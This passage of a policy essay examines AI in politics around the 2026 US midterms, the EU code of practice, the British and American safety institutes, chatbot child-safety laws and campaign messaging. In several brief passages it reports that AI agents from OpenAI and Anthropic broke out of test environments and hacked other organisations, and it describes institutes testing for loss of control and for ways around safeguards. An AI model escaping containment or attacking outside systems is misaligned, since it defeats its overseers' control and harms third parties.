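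After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats and, by Gage's count, lost all three competitive races it entered. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where press reports say the group spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

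These results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Democrats did well overall, taking more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The Public First network backed candidates in both parties who favoured safeguards, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. If views on AI had decided these races, its Republicans should have done better. The winning Democrats included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, but he ran for Pelosi's seat in San Francisco, which a Democrat was almost certain to hold.

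Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent money attacking candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Gage credits them with 11 defeats out of 11, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups attacked him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has a similar problem. It found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard, but it does not compare them with Republicans who won. If most House Republicans in close races were boosters, most of the losers would be too.

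### How much voters cared

Pollsters got wildly different answers about whether AI mattered in the election:

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Named AI or data centres, in their own words, as the most important issue for their vote | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Said that AI drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC, October | Named AI data centres as the country's most important issue | 3% |
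| NBC exit poll | Said that data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

The Times figure comes from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*. They concluded before the vote that the truth lay between the claims of the safety groups and those of the industry. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, gave his result at a Newsweek event, which Mills (2026) covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses both NBC polls, and Gage gives the exact exit-poll figure.

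These numbers are compatible because pollsters asked different questions. In the exit poll, people could call any number of issues a major factor, so they did not have to choose between data centres and the price of food. The weights in Wlezien's model must add up to one, and only the other three polls made people choose between issues. Those three polls suggest that the average weight for AI was very small. But they miss people for whom AI was a strong second or third concern, and they undercount people who were angry about electricity prices and blamed data centres, but named the cost of living as their main issue.

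Campaigns clearly believed that the issue could help them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. Yet Democrats who emphasised data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so Democrats could not use them to stand out. Candidates in difficult races may also have been quicker to try a new message, which would produce the same pattern even if the advertisements helped.

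Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding about data centres alone. Opponents of development won 40 of 41. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor at the same event, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre built in their community.

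This opposition had little to do with AGI. People complained about electricity bills, water use and "soulless" buildings where nobody seemed to work. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done but felt the world was moving too fast and out of their control. That feeling is closer to worries about AGI than a complaint about water is. Persily thought executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to it, though nobody has measured by how much.

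### Whether attention passes laws or blocks them

In this case, public attention helped block legislation more reliably than it helped pass it. The moratorium needed a majority in both chambers, so its opponents needed only a few Republican senators who did not want to defend a vote for it to parents or musicians. To pass a frontier safety law, legislators have to agree on a text, overcome opposition from the companies and find a governor or president who will sign it. SB 1047 was widely publicized, but Newsom vetoed it. The publicity in September 2026 had not led to a federal law by the election.

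Local measures are the clearest exception, and some are binding bans or moratoriums that voters passed directly. They could slow the race slightly by making data centres harder to build, though a company can often build in another county instead. They also don't make a model safer once it is built. Mamo noted that parts of the country still want the investment and thought a national ban would be a mistake.

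Blocking preemption is not always good for safety, either. The moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them, so people worried about AGI had good reason to oppose it. The choice was harder with the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would have replaced state disclosure rules with federal audits of the companies most likely to build AGI. Many of the same groups opposed the draft, largely to protect state laws on other subjects.

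*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats had won control of Congress. Before the election, Representative Greg Casar had promised that a Democratic House would summon AI chief executives to testify. From January 2027, Democrats can refuse to pass preemption or demand major concessions in return. They cannot pass a frontier safety law over Trump's veto without many Republican votes, and so far Republican voters have shown more interest in stopping data centres than in how companies test their models.

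## The EU code of practice and the AI safety institutes

The EU code of practice and the AI safety institutes are the main evidence on whether governments can restrain AI companies without public pressure. The European Commission began work on the code, which covers general-purpose AI, on 30 September 2024, the day after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups had signed up to take part, but few European voters ever heard of it. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, and the code was supposed to explain how. The safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the time of the Bletchley summit have also worked mostly out of public view.

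### Drafting the code

The Commission chose independent experts to lead four working groups. Three of the groups wrote the safety chapter, which appeared as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They covered how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should organise to manage them. Bengio led the technical group.

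The experts published several drafts and revised each in response to comments. The chairs also held separate workshops with companies that build the models. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for the most capable models, but no performance indicators for checking compliance. The chairs strengthened the reporting requirements instead. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, has ten safety commitments, but each contains several measures, so their number is a poor measure of how strict they are.

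The law behind the code drew more public attention. Legislators wrote most of its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups. They failed, probably in part because of the attention AI was getting that year.

### What the safety chapter requires

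The chapter applies to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

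A developer that signs the code must write a framework for managing these risks and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and holds back the release if the risk is too high. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

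Under one commitment, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the whole system works. It must also give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such rules are common in other dangerous industries, and they make it harder for a chief executive to weaken a safety team by withholding resources.

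The main weakness is that companies still make many of the important judgements. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure but accept very different risks.

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code went further than the law. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

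### Enforcement in late 2026

The obligations took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not punish anyone. It held technical talks with the companies instead. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, the Commission can remove a model from the European market.

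The AI Office has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office. Its chair is Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of the race narrative. Employees of AI companies can also report violations through a confidential whistleblower channel.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December,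 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

These would be the first real test of the law, and the Commission might lose. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers models that escape during testing. The Commission could respond that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the lawyers are right, the law has a serious gap, because a company could build AGI and use it internally for months before putting it on the market.

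It is also unclear how much of this enforcement came from quiet governance. The Office gained its powers and confronted its first major incidents in the same summer, so nobody can tell how hard it would have pressed the companies if the hacks had not made headlines. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complains that the most demanding obligations still depend on companies' own declarations. The organisations behind it want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results.

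### The British and American institutes

The British AI Security Institute tests whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Its staff also study how well models can act without supervision and whether people could lose control of them. They may compare a model's answers with those of specialists, set it hacking problems of increasing difficulty, or try to get it to give answers its developer has blocked. In 2025 they reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested.

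The British institute has no legal right to test companies' models. It depends on promises companies made at Bletchley and on later agreements. In spring 2024 the press reported that several companies had still not let it examine models before release. The American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Companies gain from such tests because government scientists know things about weapons that a private laboratory may not, but a company that disliked the results could still release its model.

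Both institutes changed after elections. Britain's Labour government kept the institute that the Conservatives had founded, but in February 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name and said the institute would focus on security and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing rival countries' AI and defending American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. That autumn it published a comparison in which DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as proof of American dominance. The tests still had some safety value, since they measured how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's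 agents. But the institute, which Biden's officials had created to study dangers, was now also helping the United States compete.

### Who benefits from quiet politics

Culpepper's theory of quiet politics explains both why the companies cooperated and why that might be worrying. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) starts from the premise that voters can follow only a few issues, and that governments respond to voters only when they think voters are paying attention. On other issues, expertise and contacts count for more, and business usually has plenty of both. Leaving a decision to a committee of experts favours business further, because companies employ or appoint many of the experts. Opponents with less money win mainly when they can interest the press and the public.

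If AI fits this pattern, the number of companies that signed the EU code suggests that it was not much of a burden to them. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the code did impose a burden, but companies with safety teams and published policies were already doing part of what it required.

Groups other than business can also benefit from quiet politics. Culpepper cites research on Danish trade unions, which are organised well enough to make good deals out of public view. AI safety researchers may be in a similar position. They are few, but officials need their expertise, and several of them helped lead the drafting in Brussels. Voters with a vague fear of AI don't have that access.

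Publicity does not always defeat business, either. Culpepper describes how Swiss companies lost a referendum on executive pay but won one on inheritance tax, after their associations persuaded voters that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Companies are weaker when they disagree. After the financial crisis, large British banks saw that the government would impose tough reforms, and each looked after itself instead of defending the industry. AI companies are also divided over regulation, so a government can gain some advantage over them even when voters are not watching.

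### Leicht's case for keeping AI quiet

In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that once AI becomes a major political issue, policy will depend on the public mood about other things and have little to do with the merits of particular rules. He disagrees with the many advocates who assume that as AI affects more people's lives, voters will care more, politicians will take an interest, and policy will move towards what the public wants.

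Leicht's first reason is that AI's effects are hard to see. Its benefits may be spread thinly, as slightly faster growth or new drugs that arrive years later, while local job losses are easy to notice. Voters may blame AI for unemployment it did not cause. The risks that worry him most, such as engineered diseases and AI agents that behave unpredictably, may give little warning before they do serious harm. Many of the public figures most hostile to AI also think it is a scam, so their supporters may come to dislike AI without understanding why it could be dangerous.

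Politicians then fit AI into arguments they were already making. Those who oppose corporate power or criticise big technology companies, for example, add AI companies to their list of targets. Whether they keep talking about AI depends on how well it serves those arguments and on how voters feel about the economy, neither of which is under the control of the people who made AI a public issue.

Leicht still supports publicity in some cases. He thinks it works well for blocking bills, as with the defeated moratorium on state AI laws, because opponents need only agree that they dislike something. It is also necessary for large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, which legislators would never agree to quietly. He thinks a public fight over jobs is coming anyway, and advises people to prepare for it. For example, those who want to help workers could persuade populist politicians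 now that a general rise in corporate tax would be as popular as a special tax on AI use, and much better policy.

Frontier safety rules differ because an imprecise rule can do the opposite of what its supporters want. Leicht fears that heavy-handed regulation would lead companies to use their best models only inside their own labs, where the public would have less influence over them. Such regulation might also be tied to technical details that soon go out of date. He thinks treaties need similar care because negotiators have to make subtle trades, which is difficult under constant political demands. He thinks a popular movement for a pause is doomed and expects progress to come from high-level meetings. He suggests that industry and safety groups gain time by using their political spending to encourage politicians to talk about something else.

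Leicht's main example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he treats as part of the push for an AI pause. He thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because it already saw large corporations as a threat. Safety advocates got them interested earlier and influenced how they talked about it. Leicht admits that this "sounds a lot like success", but he calls the bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". He says it had almost no chance of passing and that even sympathisers defended it only as a way to send a message. He thinks advocates should have worked out beforehand what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose about AI and workers.

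The EU code is probably the best example in Leicht's favour. It draws distinctions that would be hard to explain at a rally, such as that between owning a risk and overseeing it, and experts had almost ten months to work them out. The Biden–Xi agreement on nuclear weapons also came from quiet diplomacy. But both examples are limited, because the code gets its force from a law that legislators finished amid great public attention, and the nuclear agreement was very narrow.

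### How AI bills became partisan

Evidence from American state legislatures gives some support to Leicht's worry that politicians will absorb AI into older disputes. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties. Neither party yet owned the issue, legislators trusted academics who seemed nonpartisan, and sponsors could attach a bill to whichever policy area was least controversial.

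Cooperation became harder partly because AI became linked to issues the parties already disagreed on. Lobbying also became better coordinated, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones, so quiet agreement may have lasted only while bills required little. The evidence is limited, because only about 2% of the legislators surveyed responded, and the case studies covered only bills that passed, which excludes any that died in partisan fights.

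Jacobson and colleagues also studied laws about specific uses of AI, and laws on frontier safety may work differently. Most of Biden's reporting rule for frontier models was too technical for voters to notice, yet Republicans promised to repeal his order. They may have objected to Biden more than to the order's contents. Avoiding publicity does not protect a policy that one party enacts alone, whereas the highly public campaign against the moratorium drew support from both parties.

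### Replies to Leicht

Leicht himself raises the objection that companies will accept regulation only if they fear something worse from the public. He thinks advocates who believe this are behaving rationally, and he directs his answer mostly at the companies. He warns that if they refuse every compromise, they will drive moderate advocates to campaign alongside populists and will eventually get much harsher rules. He also denies that safety groups are weak outsiders, since they have money and good access in Washington.

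Leicht's answer relies on the public threat that he wants to postpone. Companies would have little reason to compromise if they expected advocates to keep AI out of politics indefinitely. Leicht thinks the prospect of future public anger is enough, but somebody has to make that prospect believable. In the United States, supporters of federal preemption offered audits only after they lost the moratorium vote. European officials also seem to find public anger useful. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the November midterms, partly because it hoped the voter backlash against technology companies would help.

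The public may not notice when policies adopted with little publicity are undone. When Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule and his administration gave the American institute new priorities, few voters probably knew what they were losing. But the British institute survived a change of government with most of its technical work intact, and repealing the EU's rules would take a new law. A basis in law and support from more than one party seem to protect a policy better than publicity does, though publicity still matters if it helps to pass the law.

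The democratic objection troubles Leicht too. He replies that voters elect representatives to work on difficult problems and can judge the results afterwards. He wants to give officials a quiet period at least until the next presidential election, in 2028. His argument is a reasonable defence of letting a committee work on a bill without constant publicity, but a weaker one of using political money to keep politicians from discussing AI, because voters can judge a record only if somebody tells them about it. The delay would also do much more harm if AGI arrived before 2028, since a later vote could not undo an irreversible mistake.

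### Strength of the rules and effect on the race

Quiet governance produced one set of rules that officials can enforce and two institutes that depend on companies' goodwill:

| | Legal basis | Can officials insist on testing a model? | Can they stop a release? | Sign of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | AI Act | Yes, since August 2026 | They can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | None linked to the code |
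| British institute | Companies' consent | No | No | None linked to its tests |
| American centre | Companies' consent | No | No | Since 2025, its tasks have included assessing foreign rivals and opposing foreign regulation |

As written, the EU's rules are stronger than SB 53, but by early December 2026 the AI Office had not announced any fines or formal investigations under its rules for general-purpose models.

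These bodies do not seem to have caused much racing, but they did not prevent it either. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, while the experts were still drafting the code, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI and said that the AI race was far from over. At the same summit, US Vice President JD Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". After companies and governments complained that regulation was hurting European competitiveness, the EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027, but left its rules for the most capable models in place.

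European and American leaders did not need publicity from safety advocates to reach these views. The people who decide to race are mostly officials and executives who were already paying close attention to AI, so keeping the subject from voters does little to change what they believe. Safety testing may even interest them more, since a report on how well a model can hack is useful both to officials who defend networks and to those who want to attack them.

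## Chatbot and child-safety laws

While Leicht would like to keep AI out of politics for now, other campaigners want to make it a political issue without bringing up AGI. They would warn voters about harms that are already visible, especially to children, and hope that the resulting laws would also help with larger dangers. This should be less likely to speed up the race, since warnings that chatbots harm teenagers give governments no reason to compete to build them. The best test so far is a California law on companion chatbots, although its supporters wanted to protect children rather than control AGI.

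### From two deaths to a California law

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company in October 2024. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over their son's suicide.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used Google search data to compare the public reaction to these stories with the reaction to the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the events of 2023, then jumped when the press covered Raine's death. Search data are volatile and a weak measure of lasting interest, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, but the difference was large.

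Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) three months after Setzer's mother sued. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. Publicity probably contributed more to this law than to Biden's executive order, because SB 243 deals with the harm that the families had described. AI safety advocates deserve little credit for the law, since writing it required no knowledge of AGI.

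The law covers chatbots that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images for these users. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

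OpenAI and other companies that may build AGI probably have to comply with the law, because some people use their general assistants for companionship. But they can comply by adding notices and filters to a finished product. The law doesn't cover how a developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities or protects it from theft. It also exempts bots used only for internal research, so a company that built AGI and kept it in the laboratory would have no duties under the law.

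An earlier draft of SB 243 would have been more useful for AGI governance. According to a California Legislature analysis, that draft included regular audits by independent third parties and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use. The analysis names an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet as the main opponent. The final law contains neither the audits nor the ban. It does require annual reports from July 2027, but companies will send them to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, whose staff have no reason to learn about frontier models.

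The lawsuits may have changed companies' behaviour more than the law did. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a wave of lawsuits, according to the 2026 forum post *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*. SB 243 doesn't require such a ban. But a court can award damages only after someone is harmed, which would be too late for an irreversible catastrophe.

### Bills in Congress

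Other states soon followed California. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills (Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed banning AI companions for minors. Two more bipartisan pairs of senators introduced chatbot bills in the summer of 2026. John Curtis and Adam Schiff's SAFE KIDS Act would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Andy Kim and Jon Husted's bill would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

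In June the House passed a wider package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the package left out a "duty of care", a legal obligation to protect young users from harm, which senators considered essential. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* quotes senators who called the House package "toothless". Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

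Sponsors of the chatbot bills describe them as regulating products that children use, not the training or testing of frontier models. The bills also have opponents outside the industry. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised another federal bill for interfering in family decisions. Ambrose opposes age verification and blanket bans, and warns that differing state laws would make compliance harder. The industry uses a similar complaint to argue that federal law should override state rules on frontier models.

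### Which warnings move people

Some experimental evidence supports leading with present harms. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

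Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children got the most consistent scores, so the exact wording mattered less than for other themes. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters. Large-scale danger therefore does not always put people off, and a weapon may be easier to picture than a machine that escapes control.

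Forcing people to choose is useful because most will call almost any risk serious when a pollster asks about it alone. But the results only rank the messages against each other, and don't show whether any of them would get people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial produced a different order. According to the forum post, in March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction was a poor message for mobilising people in both studies, but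 the results for jobs differed, so a campaign that works in one country may not work in another.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge borrowing these explanations from research on other subjects.

People may respond better to a longer explanation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. The audience was unusual, since few random groups of voters would start at 50%, and how long the change lasted is unknown.

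Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two approaches. In July and August, conservative and liberal focus groups used dials to rate a script as they listened. The script began with present problems, such as harm to children, and moved on to catastrophe. In the first round, it cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Both groups then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. The report gives no numbers, and focus groups are too small to represent the country, but the results suggest that campaigners who start with harm to children can also bring up AGI.

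### Coalitions and durable laws

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that AI safety advocates can never match the industry's money and influence without allies. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that what it passes will depend on which organised groups take part. The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws is evidence for his view, since child-safety campaigners gave senators a reason to vote against the industry.

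Child-safety laws can also survive strong opposition. Britain's Online Safety Act followed the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the act, and many users get round its age checks. But Parliament rejected repeal, and the government has extended the act to AI chatbots. A British bill on AI stalled over the same period, according to the forum post. In the United States, Trump's proposal to override state AI rules exempted child-safety laws but not frontier safety laws.

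Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a "spillover", in which anger about a specific harm leads to safety testing, independent audits, company liability and whistleblower protection. Officials could later use the same tools against catastrophic risks. The paper warns that campaigns could instead stop at shallow measures such as age restrictions on chatbots.

SB 243 is closer to the shallow outcome, because legislators removed the audits, the part most likely to spill over. Its right to sue is more general, but applies only to violations of this law. States have obtained stronger tools by regulating frontier AI directly. SB 53 already required frontier developers to report serious incidents, and according to the forum post, Illinois adopted a frontier safety law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits. Public worry about children may have made legislators more willing to regulate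 AI in general, but nobody has shown that it helped to pass the Illinois law.

Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement would eventually drop the issue of existential risk, and that measures that mobilise the public, such as child-safety laws, are not necessarily good policy. The content of SB 243 supports his view. McCoy could reply that safety advocates were not organised enough to keep the audits in the bill, and that staying away would hardly have helped.

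### Does one worry crowd out another?

If public attention is limited, a campaign about child safety could leave less of it for AGI. So far, most of the debate has been about the opposite concern, that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. *Nature* argued this in a 2023 editorial and added that talk of doom encourages countries to race.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the distraction claim between February and June 2024. The researchers recruited 10,800 people online, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news items about existential risk, a second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real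 headlines and opening lines to sound like the *New York Times*.

The items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
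| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 increase was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, which is the best evidence for distraction, just missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

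The experiments show that reading about extinction for a few minutes does not make people dismiss bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a legislature has limited time, whereas a person can rate both concerns higher at once. The main analysis also does not cover whether reading about present harms reduces concern about extinction, the effect that should worry AGI campaigners who adopt this strategy. The researchers did not ask whether people wanted their country to build AI faster, so they did not test the claim about racing.

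Attention to the two kinds of harm may grow together if AI as a whole draws attention away from other issues. In August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" rose while searches for "AI suicide" rose much more. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the smaller rise as a side effect of the larger one, which is consistent with attention to both growing together.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also looked for evidence for each step of the distraction claim and found little support for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but they thought ChatGPT explained the growth better than talk of extinction. Politicians had not neglected present harms either, since Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the month he vetoed SB 1047. They accepted that some choices conflict. For example, removing bias from training data may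 do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The paper is not from a neutral source, because Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

### Critics who reject the AGI framing

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people. They argue that AGI is the wrong way to think about AI policy, not just a poor campaign message. If people assume that AGI is coming, they debate how to align it with human values instead of whether companies should build it and under what limits.

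Müller and Spielkamp's second objection is to calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, so that even a 1% chance outweighs any injustice today. The probabilities come from experts' guesses about something unprecedented, and the calculation leaves no room for rights that a government should not trade away. They think it favours one moral theory, though it looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction. They add that companies can fund research on distant dangers without giving up any current profits.

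This is a good argument against letting the risk of extinction override everything else, but most of the case for frontier rules doesn't depend on future generations. Someone who thinks AI could kill many people alive today within ten years can support those rules for ordinary reasons. The complaint about inevitability also fits poorly with people who want a pause, because they deny that anyone has to build AGI.

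AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. It wants strong safeguards for an uncertain future and assessments of how AI affects people's rights. Those assessments could help build independent expertise, which SB 243 does not do. However, an assessor who looks only for documented harms would struggle to justify limits on a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

### What child safety cannot do for a treaty

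California can pass a law to protect its own teenagers whatever China does, but an agreement to limit AGI needs a commitment from China. It also requires both governments to be alarmed about AGI, as in the assurance game. Campaigners cannot alarm a president about AGI by talking about companion chatbots.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a campaign that leaves out AGI doesn't raise officials' estimates of either W, the winner's advantage, or C, the harm from losing control. This is safer than publicity that raises W, but officials are left to base both estimates on what other people say, including executives who describe AGI as a prize. The Engagious focus groups are a small piece of evidence for stating the larger stakes. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

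### Does opposition to data centres slow AI?

Campaigns against data centres also leave AGI out, but they could slow its development if they reduce the computing power available to train models. According to the forum post, more than 800 groups oppose projects in 49 states, and that number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. The post also reports that opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

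The post compares the 300 or so people at PauseAI's largest protest, in London, with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a march, but this petition stopped the data centre.

The dollar figures are a poor measure of lost computing power. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones and count planned spending, some of which might never have happened. A few giant proposals can also dominate the total. Project Jupiter, a single development in New Mexico, is planned to cost $165 billion, more than all the projects that opponents reportedly stalled in 2025 combined.

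Opposition to data centers slows AI only if it reduces the total amount of computing power, rather than just moving it to another county. If chips are scarcer than sites, a company that loses a site can install the same chips elsewhere. It can also use more of its remaining computing power for training and serve fewer customers. A training run postponed because the developer couldn't get a site or electricity would be better evidence. The published figures include no such case, and they don't show that AI progress slowed.

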